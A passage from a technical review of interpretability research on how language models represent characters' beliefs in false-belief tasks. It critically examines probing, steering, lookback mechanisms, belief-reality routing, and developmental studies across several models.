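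Better models have not ended the dispute. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the leading models match human performance on many written tests, but that changes in the format can still make them fail. They are also better at predicting what someone will do than at acting on the prediction. For example, a model may correctly say that its opponent always plays rock, but then choose scissors and lose. Some models make the opposite of the classic mistake and attribute a false belief to a character who knows the truth, because the story resembles a false-belief test.

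The probing studies used older and mostly much smaller models, many of which did badly on BigToM, while GPT-4 had a joint score of 97% on the benchmark's basic belief questions. The studies therefore mainly examine whether a model that gives wrong answers about beliefs still has correct internal representations of those beliefs.

### Two labels for every statement

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a BigToM story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", without asking a question. They stored the output of all 1,024 attention heads at the last token and trained separate linear probes on each head.

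Every statement has two labels. The oracle label is whether the statement is true in the story, and the protagonist label is whether the main character believes it.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Milk named in the statement | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond | True | True |
| Yes | Oat | False | False |
| No | Almond | True | False |
| No | Oat | False | True |

Many heads, especially in the middle layers, predicted the oracle label accurately. The best one averaged 97.8% over 100 random training-validation splits. For the protagonist label, most heads did no better than guessing. A group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% in the split the researchers plotted, but the best average over the 100 splits was 78.3%. The ten best heads were all in layer 10.

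Zhu and colleagues also trained a four-way probe to identify the exact row of the table. Its best accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. They conclude that the model represents both its own belief about the story and the character's. But the oracle label is only loosely the model's "own belief", because it records a fact about the story regardless of how the model would answer.

### What each label requires

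The oracle label depends only on which milk the statement names. The pitcher ends up containing almond milk in both versions of the story, so the probe doesn't need information about whether Noor saw the swap. It may not need the story at all. BigToM's plots usually involve something going wrong, and the wording of a statement often reveals whether it describes the situation before or after that happens. In the first eight stories that Zhu and colleagues print to show the effect of steering, the final states include a damaged coral, crushed tomatoes, an empty oyster and a projector that has turned off. Someone who read only the statements could guess most of the oracle labels. A baseline that receives only the statement would show how much of the 97.8% such cues explain.

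The protagonist label is harder because it depends on both whether the statement names the real contents and whether Noor sees the swap. It matches the oracle label when she sees the swap and is its opposite when she does not. A linear probe that reads these two facts as separate features cannot compute the protagonist label, for the same reason that linear probes for disc colour failed on Othello-GPT.

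A straight line can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so such a probe could reach at most 75% accuracy. In practice its accuracy would usually be near 50%, because the examples push its weights in opposite directions. Probes on most heads may therefore fail to predict the protagonist label even if those heads encode both facts.

The best heads did slightly better than 75%, and their errors do not look like those of a simple rule. A rule that is right for three of the four combinations would score 100% on one version of the stories and 50% on the other. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories. This suggests that some heads in layer 10 carry at least a partial combination of the two facts. But the margin is small, and the reported confidence interval of 77.4% to 79.2% only covers variation between splits of the same stories.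 Results on new stories could differ by more than this interval implies.

The four-way probe's score is weaker evidence than it seems. The probe needs only o and s to identify the row of the table, and it can read them as two separate features because it has a separate set of weights for each row. If o and s are plotted on two axes, the four combinations form the corners of a square, and each corner is the furthest point in its own direction. The probe could therefore do well on a head that records which milk the statement names and whether Noor saw the swap, even if the head doesn't combine them into a belief.

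Zhu and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer were more accurate overall, but such probes can combine the two facts even if the model does not. Even a perfect linear probe for the protagonist label would not show whether the model tracks beliefs in general or applies a rule that fits this dataset, such as reversing the answer when the last sentence contains "not".

### Steering towards the character's view

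To test whether the model uses these signals, Zhu and colleagues changed the outputs of the heads with the best probes while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Each selected head's output a became

a + ασθ,

where θ is a direction taken from a probe, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it and α sets the strength. They edited 16 heads in Mistral-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about what the protagonist believes.

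| Direction | Mistral-7B, true belief | Mistral-7B, false belief | Mistral-7B, both | DeepSeek-7B, true belief | DeepSeek-7B, false belief | DeepSeek-7B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Protagonist label true | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Oracle label false | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Protagonist true and oracle false | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

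The last direction, which comes from the four-way probe, had by far the largest effect on Mistral-7B. The model's accuracy on false-belief questions doubled, and its joint score rose from 31% to 58%. A random direction changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on the direction and not merely on disturbing the heads. Steering barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which went from 57.5% to 57.7%.

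The most direct test of whether the model uses the decoded protagonist label was to intervene with the direction from the protagonist probe, but this had no clear effect on Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger oracle signal may have overpowered it. Another possible reason is that the probe learned whether a single statement is true for Noor, while the multiple-choice question names both kinds of milk. Strengthening "true for Noor" would then favour neither answer.

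The four-way direction has a clearer meaning because it corresponds to the last row of the label table, where Noor has missed the swap and the statement names the original milk. Pushing the model towards this row could make it treat the swap as unseen, whatever the story says. It should then favour the original milk in both versions, raising accuracy on false-belief questions and lowering it on true-belief questions, as happened in both models.

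The three published scores are enough to work out how many pairs of questions changed in each way:

| Result for a pair of questions | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | DeepSeek-7B, before | DeepSeek-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |
| Only the true-belief question right | 64% | 27% | 36% | 25% |
| Only the false-belief question right | 2% | 8% | 10% | 36% |
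| Both wrong | 3% | 7% | 17% | 1% |

In DeepSeek-7B, steering more than tripled the share of pairs in which only the false-belief answer was right. The model mostly became more likely to give the outdated belief even when the character had seen the change, which is a shift in preference rather than a better understanding of what the character knows. Even a random direction gave a slightly higher joint score than the four-way direction.

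Mistral-7B improved in a more useful way. Before steering, it usually gave the real state of the world in both versions. A general shift towards the original state can correct one answer without making the other wrong only if the model already favoured the original state more when the character had not seen the change. The rise in the joint score therefore suggests that Mistral-7B already distinguished the two versions but had a badly placed cut-off between the answers.

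For three of the eight printed stories, the unsteered model chose the wrong letter but described the correct belief beside it. In one, a cat crushes a cook's tomatoes while he is away, and the model picked the letter for "crushed" but then wrote that the cook believes they are ripe and perfect. The grading counted this as an error, and steering made the letter match the text. Some of the improvement therefore came from better formatting, and in these cases the output already contained the information that a probe might seem to reveal.

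### Do the directions work on other tasks?

If the direction concerns beliefs, it should also help with other questions that depend on them. Zhu and colleagues applied the four-way directions from the belief questions to two other BigToM tasks. In one, the model predicts what the protagonist will do next, and in the other, it infers her belief from an action without being told whether she saw the change.

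| Task and model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the action, Mistral-7B | 92% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 26% → 33% |
| Predict the action, DeepSeek-7B | 77% → 75% | 48% → 57% | 31% → 37% |
| Infer belief from action, Mistral-7B | 91% → 73% | 22% → 38% | 16% → 22% |
| Infer belief from action, DeepSeek-7B | 64% → 57% | 50% → 57% | 29% → 28% |

The directions transferred to the other tasks, but their effect was weaker than on the original task. Predicting actions gives the better evidence, since false-belief accuracy rose by 9 or 10 points while true-belief accuracy barely fell. For inferring beliefs from actions, the results look more like a shift towards the outdated state.

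The researchers also tried the Mistral-7B direction on ToMi, an older dataset with a different style of story. In one example, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Steering raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, but its accuracy on all questions rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%. The direction therefore probably doesn't depend on BigToM's exact wording. It might still reflect a general preference for where things were at the start, because that is the right answer to false-belief questions in ToMi too.

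### Larger models and further training

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It used the same stories and labels but probed the residual stream at each layer instead of single attention heads.

Oracle probes quickly approached 100% accuracy in most models and reached 95% even in Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Such a small model is very unlikely to follow the plots well, so this supports the suspicion that shallow cues are enough to predict the oracle label.

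Protagonist probes did badly in the early layers and improved in the middle ones. They also did better in larger models, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap between these two models to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on almost seven times as many tokens. Further training to follow instructions raised the best accuracy by up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 points for Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference for Llama-2-70B.

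These gains are harder to explain by shallow cues than the oracle scores are. Every model reads the same stories, so a probe can improve only if more of the relevant information is easy to read from the activations. Before the last token, larger models may combine what happened with what the character saw, while smaller ones do not.

The models' own answers were often less accurate than the probes. Llama-2-13B got 52% of true-belief and 44% of false-belief questions right, while a linear probe on its activations was about 80% accurate. But the model, unlike the probe, had no labelled examples to learn from and had to answer in multiple-choice format. Llama-2-7B scored 44% on true-belief questions, on false-belief questions and on both together in all three BigToM tasks, most likely because it always picked the option in the same position. If so, its answers contain no information about beliefs,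 and comparing them with a probe cannot show that the model had information it failed to use.

### What shuffled labels can rule out

To check their probes, Bortoletto and colleagues trained new ones on randomly shuffled protagonist labels, and these performed at chance on held-out examples. They also compressed the activations to a few principal components, which leaves a probe with far fewer weights to fit, and found that probes kept most of their accuracy. They conclude that the original probes capture structured beliefs rather than spurious correlations.

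The controls only make it unlikely that the high scores come from luck, an error in the evaluation or the number of weights alone. They can't show whether a probe relies on shallow cues, because shuffling removes the connection between the labels and every property of the text. Suppose a probe relies entirely on the word "not" in the last sentence and on which milk the statement names. After shuffling, neither cue predicts the label, so this probe would fall to chance, as would one that reads a real belief.

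Shuffling labels among individual examples is also a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's fixed random tags. A probe can't memorise anything from shuffled labels that would carry over to new examples, so even a very powerful one should score at chance.

Another problem is that protagonist probes in the early layers scored below 50%, which Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They found the same effect when they reproduced the first study, whose code had raised all such scores to 50%. The cause may be the one Yen found in experiments on knowledge conflicts. The two versions of Noor's story are nearly identical but have opposite protagonist labels, and one may be in the training set while the other is in the test set.

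Researchers could test the probes more strictly by writing each story in both directions, with the coworker swapping oat milk for almond milk in one version and almond for oat in the other, so that the statement alone could not reveal the oracle label. They could also add a customer who sees the swap when Noor does not, and who misses it when Noor sees it. Every story would then contain both "sees" and "does not see", and a probe could succeed only if the model had connected each observation with the right person. Separate work on the circuits that keep beliefs apart from reality examines how models make this connection.

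### Sensitivity to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompt in four ways and measured the effect on the probes. Stating Noor's initial belief in the story raised accuracy on the protagonist label. Three other changes generally lowered it:

- adding ten random tokens before the statement
- adding a second statement from an unrelated story
- specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story.

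The last result surprised the researchers, who had expected the clarification to help. Oracle probes' performance barely changed, and was still about 95% with the unrelated statement. The researchers conclude that models represent the real state of the story robustly but others' beliefs only weakly.

That may be right, but the protagonist label depends on both o and s, so any disturbance that makes either harder to read will damage it. The oracle label depends only on o. The unrelated statement adds another difficulty because the probe reads only the last token, which now follows two statements. The belief could still be present at an earlier token, such as the end of the first statement.

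### A steering vector without probes

Bortoletto and colleagues then steered the models with contrastive activation addition, which needs no probe. For each layer, they computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between the layer's activations with the right answer and with the wrong one. They then added a multiple of this vector at every token the model generated. For Llama-2-70B, this requires 80 vectors, one per layer, compared with 5,120 probes for the method that edits attention heads.

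The vectors came only from the questions about what the protagonist believes. The table shows the joint scores before and after steering on all three tasks.

| Model | State the belief | Predict the action | Infer belief from action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% → 54% | 44% → 54% | 44% → 54% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35% → 66% | 37% → 55% | 33% → 59% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47% → 91% | 38% → 54% | 31% → 87% |
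| Llama-2-70B | 78% → 95% | 48% → 73% | 32% → 83% |

These improvements are much larger than those from editing attention heads, which raised Llama-2-13B-chat's first score only to 59%. They also extend to tasks that weren't used to make the vectors. But the researchers used different layers and strengths for different measures. For Llama-2-7B, the best true-belief score came from layer 11 and the best false-belief score from layer 31. The scores therefore measure how well steering can work when the setting is chosen separately for each measure, not how well one fixed setting would work.

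It is also unclear whether the vector concerns beliefs. Its two sets of activations differ in whether the answer is right, so it may partly represent correct answers in general, or a tendency to choose an option that fits the story. A control task suggests this. The researchers replaced the important event with one that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink, and steering still improved every model's answers. They take this as evidence that the method does no harm, but it also shows that the vector helps when no character has missed anything, which would be surprising if it were specific to false beliefs.

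### Belief tests with video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that accept video as well as text. Its dataset, GridToM, contains 1,296 pairs of short videos and descriptions. In each video, two agents move around a grid with three rooms. When a door is closed, an agent can't see what happens on the other side. The door stays open in the true-belief version.

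GPT-4o answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief questions. People scored 99.9% on both. GPT-4o apparently assumed that the agent had missed the event whether or not the door was open, so its perfect score on false beliefs is almost no evidence that it can track what the agent saw. Llama-3.3-70B, given only the text, did the same even more consistently, scoring 100% and 0%.

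The researchers trained probes on the attention heads of two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards separated correct examples from incorrect ones. But an example counted as incorrect if it had the wrong belief or the wrong perspective, such as a video showing more than the agent could see. A probe could therefore succeed partly by detecting which kind of video the model had received rather than by decoding a belief.

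Steering with these probes raised LLaVA-Next-Video's joint score from 0.8% to 22.0%. Before steering, the model almost always gave the same answer to both versions of a question. Steering made its answers differ more often, but a coin toss for each version would score 25%. For Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues report that true-belief accuracy rose from 26.6% to 60.4%, false-belief accuracy stayed at about 97%, and the joint score rose from 23.6% to 31.2%. The steered scores cannot all describe the same set of answers, because a model that gets 60.4% of one version and 97.4% of the other right must get both right in at least 57.8% of the pairs.

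## How models keep a character's belief apart from reality

A probe that decodes Noor's belief about the milk does not show where the model combined what happened to the milk with what Noor saw, or whether it has a mechanism specifically for reasoning about minds. The model might handle her outdated belief the same way it would handle a photograph taken before the swap, which would also show oat milk.

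Researchers have tried to trace this computation with interchange interventions, which copy part of an activation from one run of the model into another. The clearest results come from stories simple enough that researchers can change one detail without changing anything else.

### Looking back to find an answer

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories such as one in which Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's instructions, characters only have beliefs about actions they perform or observe, and the right answer is otherwise "unknown". The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

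The researchers propose that the model gives every character, object and drink an ordering ID, a marker in its activation for whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The model then copies the markers for the character and the object to the token for the drink, where they serve as an address.

| Token | Address | Content |
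|---|---|---|
| beer | Character 1, object 1 | Marker "drink 1" and the word "beer" |
| coffee | Character 2, object 2 | Marker "drink 2" and the word "coffee" |

The question about Bob and the bottle brings the markers "character 1" and "object 1" to the last token of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head at that token gives each earlier token a weight proportional to exp(q·k / √d), where q and k are vectors computed from the last token and the earlier token, respectively, and d is the number of entries in each. When the pointer matches the address at "beer", q·k is large, so the head attends mostly to "beer" and copies some of the information there to the last token. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

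The model needs two lookbacks to answer. The first uses the pointer to fetch the marker "drink 1", and the second uses that marker to fetch the word "beer". The question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer "character 1, object 2", which matches neither address, so the answer is "unknown". The model processes the story before it reaches the question, so labelling information for later tokens to find is easier than preparing an answer to every possible question.

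To test the proposal, the researchers ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 80 pairs of prompts for each intervention. In one pair, both prompts include the same question about Carla's cup. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the correct answer is "coffee". In the second story, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the second run into the first. If the copied state contained the word for the drink, the answer should change to "tea". If it contained only the marker "drink 1", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories.

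Making the copy at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", and making it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". This is strong evidence for the markers, because the copy would not be expected to produce "beer" if the model passed along the word itself. At the last token in layers 34 to 52, a probe for the name of the drink would therefore probably fail, while a probe for "first" or "second" would succeed. The first probe would fail because of its labels, as with the colours of Othello discs.

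### What a character can see

Another version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should now believe the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives the sentence about visibility its own marker, copies that marker to later tokens, and uses the copy to attend back to the sentence.

Researchers tested this by taking activations from a story in which the character can see and copying them into one in which the character cannot. The table shows the layers at which this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

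| Activations replaced | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Sentence about visibility | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing both the address and the pointer worked, but replacing only one did not. A lookback would explain this, because replacing only one leaves two markers that do not match. Further tests suggest that the lookback retrieves Carla's marker, which would let the model use Carla's address when answering a question about Bob, but stories with only two characters are not enough to confirm this.

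The mechanism explains how models succeed, since the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They also chose models that were good at the task. Of the 15 they tested, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without the visibility sentences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% without them and 9% with them.

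A larger limitation is that nobody in these stories has a false belief. Nothing changes after a character has filled a container, so the right answer is always either the real contents or "unknown". The experiments therefore show how a model represents a character as not knowing a fact, which is easier than representing both the fact and a character's false belief about it.

A check on BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs, partly fills this gap. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from an unrelated story, in which the first of two states was the right answer, into a story about oat and almond milk. At layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as in the restaurant stories, this changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the first state in the milk story. Tests of the marker for the character in the question, the retrieved answer and the sentence about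 visibility also gave results similar to the earlier ones. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the structure of BigToM's stories did not allow them to repeat every experiment.

### A value slot and a router

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts that state both a character's belief and a conflicting fact: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should then complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The order of the two sentences varies, so a model can't succeed by always repeating the last colour. The main experiments used Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B models.

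The researchers argue that two components keep the two answers separate. A value slot holds the colour, and a router at the question determines whether the model reads out Anna's colour or the real one. Each component is a small set of directions in the activations, which the researchers found with distributed alignment search.

In one intervention on the value slot, the model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and answers "blue". In a second run, it reads that she believes the cup is red. When the researchers copy only the slot's directions from the second run's activation into the first's, the answer changes to "red", so these directions control which colour the model attributes to Anna.

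They then used the directions learned from belief questions to change answers about reality, and vice versa. In Qwen2.5-14B, the directions gave 95% as much control over the other kind of question as over the kind used to find them. The figure was 89% for Mistral-7B and 87% for OLMo-2-7B, though the paper summarises the range as 89% to 95%. The slot therefore doesn't determine whether a colour counts as believed or real. This is not very surprising, because "blue" is the same word in both clauses and there is little reason for the model to encode it in two ways.

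In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour tokens distinguished colours in the belief clause from colours in the reality clause with 100% accuracy. This distinction is easy to decode because one colour follows "believes" and the other follows "in reality". But it is absent from the directions that control the answer, so the probe would have misled someone trying to find where the model separates belief from reality.

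To find the router, the researchers used the incomplete sentence "The cup is", which models usually finish with the real colour, red. At its last token, they inserted a few directions from another text, in which someone believes that a different object has a different colour, such as green. The answer would become "green" if these directions carried a colour, or "blue", the colour Anna thinks the cup is, if they selected a perspective. It always changed to the colour Anna believes. The reverse test, which switched answers about belief to the real colour, worked equally well.

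Belief and reality have separate routers. Using one in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect, just below the 30% limit that the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs without inserting anything. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0% without the belief router, and accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2% without the reality router. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The removals are better evidence that the model normally uses these directions than the insertions are.

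### Stated and inferred beliefs

The sentence about Anna states her belief outright, which makes the task much easier than a false-belief test. Steele and colleagues therefore also used stories in which the model has to infer the belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, and then Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna paint the cup but doesn't see Ben do it, so she should think the cup is blue.

Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. Still, similar directions control the answer in both situations. In models without instruction training, directions learned from one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of their usual effect on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions learned from stated beliefs had only 47% of their usual effect on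 inferred ones.

Steele and colleagues conclude that the same slot can be filled in two ways. The text fills it directly when it states the character's belief, and a lookback fills it when the model must infer the belief from what the character saw. The lookback is less certain because they changed the text rather than the activations, so they did not locate it. They also suggest that the router may be close to the pointer that Prakash and colleagues describe, but they have not tested this.

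All the stories state exactly who saw whom and come from three short templates with a few colours and names. The results were also less stable in smaller models. Qwen2.5-14B passed the preliminary accuracy checks on all five prompt samples, while the 7B version passed on only one.

### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

A cup can also have one colour in reality and another in a painting, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper, test whether models handle all these contexts in the same way. They learned the directions that select the colour in one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied them to the others. They measured the result as

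transfer = (effect on the other context − random effect) / (effect on the original context − random effect),

where the random effect comes from random directions. For example, if the directions change 100% of answers in their own context and 83% in another, and random directions change 37%, the transfer is 0.46 / 0.63, or 0.73.

The average transfer was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. Falcon3-3B barely met that threshold, and its three runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. Directions learned from paintings transferred less well than the others. Belief did not stand out, although semantic theory treats it as a special case.

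The design of the prompts could explain why belief shares a router with hypotheticals but not with reality. Each prompt in the transfer test gives the cup one real colour and one other colour, so a signal meaning "not the real one" would be enough to pick the right answer in every context. When a text contained both what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, each belief had its own router, and neither router worked for the other belief. The shared directions may therefore mark any departure from reality, while other directions distinguish one departure from another.

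Experiments in the companion paper also showed that controlling what a model reports is different from controlling what it infers. Qwen2.5-3B learned from the prompt that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. One set of directions always changed the reported colour but never changed who received the object. Another set always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. If beliefs work the same way, directions that control what a model says a character believes may not control what it expects the character to do. This could be one reason steering with belief probes had a weaker effect on predicted actions.

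### Is the mechanism specific to minds?

Most of the lookback mechanism is not specific to reasoning about minds. Only the sentence about visibility concerns what someone can know. "Bob fills the bottle with beer" describes an event, and a model would have to connect "Bob", "bottle" and "beer" to answer an ordinary question about the bottle too. Propositional probes rely on similar connections between names and countries.

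*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, tested this more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing beliefs with photographs, as psychologists have long done with people. If someone photographs a room and the furniture is then moved, the photograph is out of date, much like the belief of someone who left before the move, but a photograph has no mind. Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track the difference between an initial representation and the current state of the world. Interventions showed that these heads matter for both beliefs and photographs. Separate heads in later layers retrieve the answer.

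Sahin concludes that models may solve classic false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches reality. The photograph results are the most direct evidence that the mechanism is not specific to minds, though they come from a single model.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used functional localisation, a method from neuroscience, to look for parts of a model that respond differently to text about minds. In one set of stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out. A control story describes a printed bus timetable that has gone out of date. The researchers used a t-test to compare the values of each entry in each layer's output on the two kinds of story. They then set the entries with the largest differences, up to 1% of the total, to zero. They did the same with stories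 about communication, economic games and moral responsibility.

One study tested whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. In the 20 models that the study altered, zeroing the selected entries lowered both scores more than zeroing the same number of entries that responded least differently.

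Tsvilodub and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Pragmatic reasoning did not reliably suffer more than performance on general language tests, and only three of the eight ways of selecting entries clearly did more harm than the control. Some of the selected entries also mattered about as much for tracking objects, which requires no theory of mind. The overlap could therefore come from a more basic ability that both kinds of task need.

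These findings are compatible with Sahin's because the two methods identify different things. Sahin's heads respond to outdated information whether it is in a mind or a photograph, while Tsvilodub and colleagues selected entries whose values differ between the two. A model could use shared heads to detect that information is outdated and other entries to represent that the story is about a person.

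### Belief heads, or copying and recall

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report separate "belief heads", which seems at first to contradict the general account. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on other models. In one example from the paper, the prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. The model must answer either where James believes the final is or where it really is. Wang and colleagues call the first ability attributed belief and the second personal belief, although the second only requires the model to give the correct location despite what James thinks.

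| Pythia-1B | Accuracy, what James believes | Accuracy, the real location |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86% | 78% |
| One attributed-belief head set to zero | 34% | 71% |
| Personal-belief heads set to zero | 100% | 21% |

The model's general ability to predict text barely changed in either case, and setting random heads to zero had little effect. The heads clearly have different functions. But the prompt contains James's answer word for word, while the correct location has to come from the model's memory. One head might copy an answer from the prompt and the others might recall a fact, as in any other knowledge conflict. This would also explain why accuracy on James's belief rose to 100% once those other heads were removed. Replacing James with an outdated brochure that gives the same wrong city would test this explanation.

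Separate heads for belief and reality would not contradict Sahin's result, because a component can distinguish belief from fact and still treat beliefs and photographs alike. Steele and colleagues also found separate routers for belief and reality, yet the directions that selected a believed colour also worked for hypotheticals. The results would conflict only if the heads that Wang and colleagues found had no effect for photographs or other outdated records, and their comparison of beliefs with facts does not test this.

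Wang and colleagues trained a small probe to recognise which kind of question the model was processing, then amplified the heads that matched it. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Adding a hint to the prompt raised it by at most 3.1 points.

### How the ability grows with size and training

Steele and colleagues found that in the stories about painters, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed and three with about 7 billion succeeded. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter acted last, which suggests that it partly relied on word order. Only the Qwen family had models of both sizes, so differences between families could explain some of the gap between sizes.

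The boundary also depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B again reached 87%, this time regardless of the order. It could apparently do this task all along, though it still could not keep a believed colour apart from a real one. Similarly, on questions about beliefs about beliefs, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 9% and the instruction-trained version 94%, but the base model reached 100% when the prompt spelled out the reasoning steps.

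On more natural stories, progress is slower. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. One character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it either in the first character's presence or absence. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word:

log odds = log(p(start) / p(end)).

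The value should be positive if the first character missed the move and negative otherwise. In 14 of the 41 models, it depended reliably on what the character had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average across models was 56.4%. In these results, accuracy rose gradually with model size, by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, rather than jumping at 7 billion.

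Both models and people were also more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". People often say "thinks" when someone is wrong, so a model can get false-belief questions right by reacting to the verb.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed this ability through training by testing saved versions of OLMo-2 and Pythia models on the same passages. They found that it required both a large enough model and enough training data. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, probably because they were trained on about a tenth as much data. The smallest OLMo-2 model did not improve despite extensive training. Only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training.

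Pythia models could not infer a character's belief from the events in these stories, so the belief heads in Pythia-1B probably help only with beliefs that the text states.

OLMo-2 13B learned to track where objects were before it learned to track what characters believed about them, which is consistent with the second ability building on the first. But it made mistakes on stories such as one in which David leaves wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The model usually identified who had moved an object, yet it tended to predict that this person thought the object was still in its old place. It was more likely to make this mistake when the other character had a false belief, as if it were attributing David's belief to Marta. It also often failed to identify who had put the object in its first location.

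At the end of the main training stage, OLMo-2 7B and 13B scored above chance on false beliefs only when the question contained "thinks", and below chance when it only described where the character looked. Accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" had fallen suddenly late in training, so some of the apparent progress on false beliefs was a growing preference for the object's old location after that verb. Later training to follow instructions improved the 13B model's answers about where a character with a false belief would look.

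These errors do not refute the lookback account, which describes other models on simpler stories. The painter stories state who saw whom, while a model reading about David has to infer that he missed the move because he was out. A model may be able to use information about who saw what when the text states it, but be poor at inferring it. Tracing lookbacks in OLMo-2 13B on the passages about Marta could show whether the error comes from a missing connection between characters and events or from the preference for the old location.

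### Tracking beliefs without a general theory

A model could attach every belief to the right character and still lack a theory of mind in the usual sense. A theory of mind also explains how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and it should apply to new situations. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this using two scenarios with the same logical structure. In one, a character can take fruit from a nearby box or from a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, the character can watch a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each fruit corresponds to a film genre, and the character may be wrong about what is on offer.

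The researchers asked GPT-4o about every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents. In both scenarios, its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that accounts for beliefs, desires and costs. Each result, taken separately, looks like evidence of a theory of mind, but GPT-4o's answers to matching questions often didn't match, whereas answers from a single theory should.

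| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two scenarios |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

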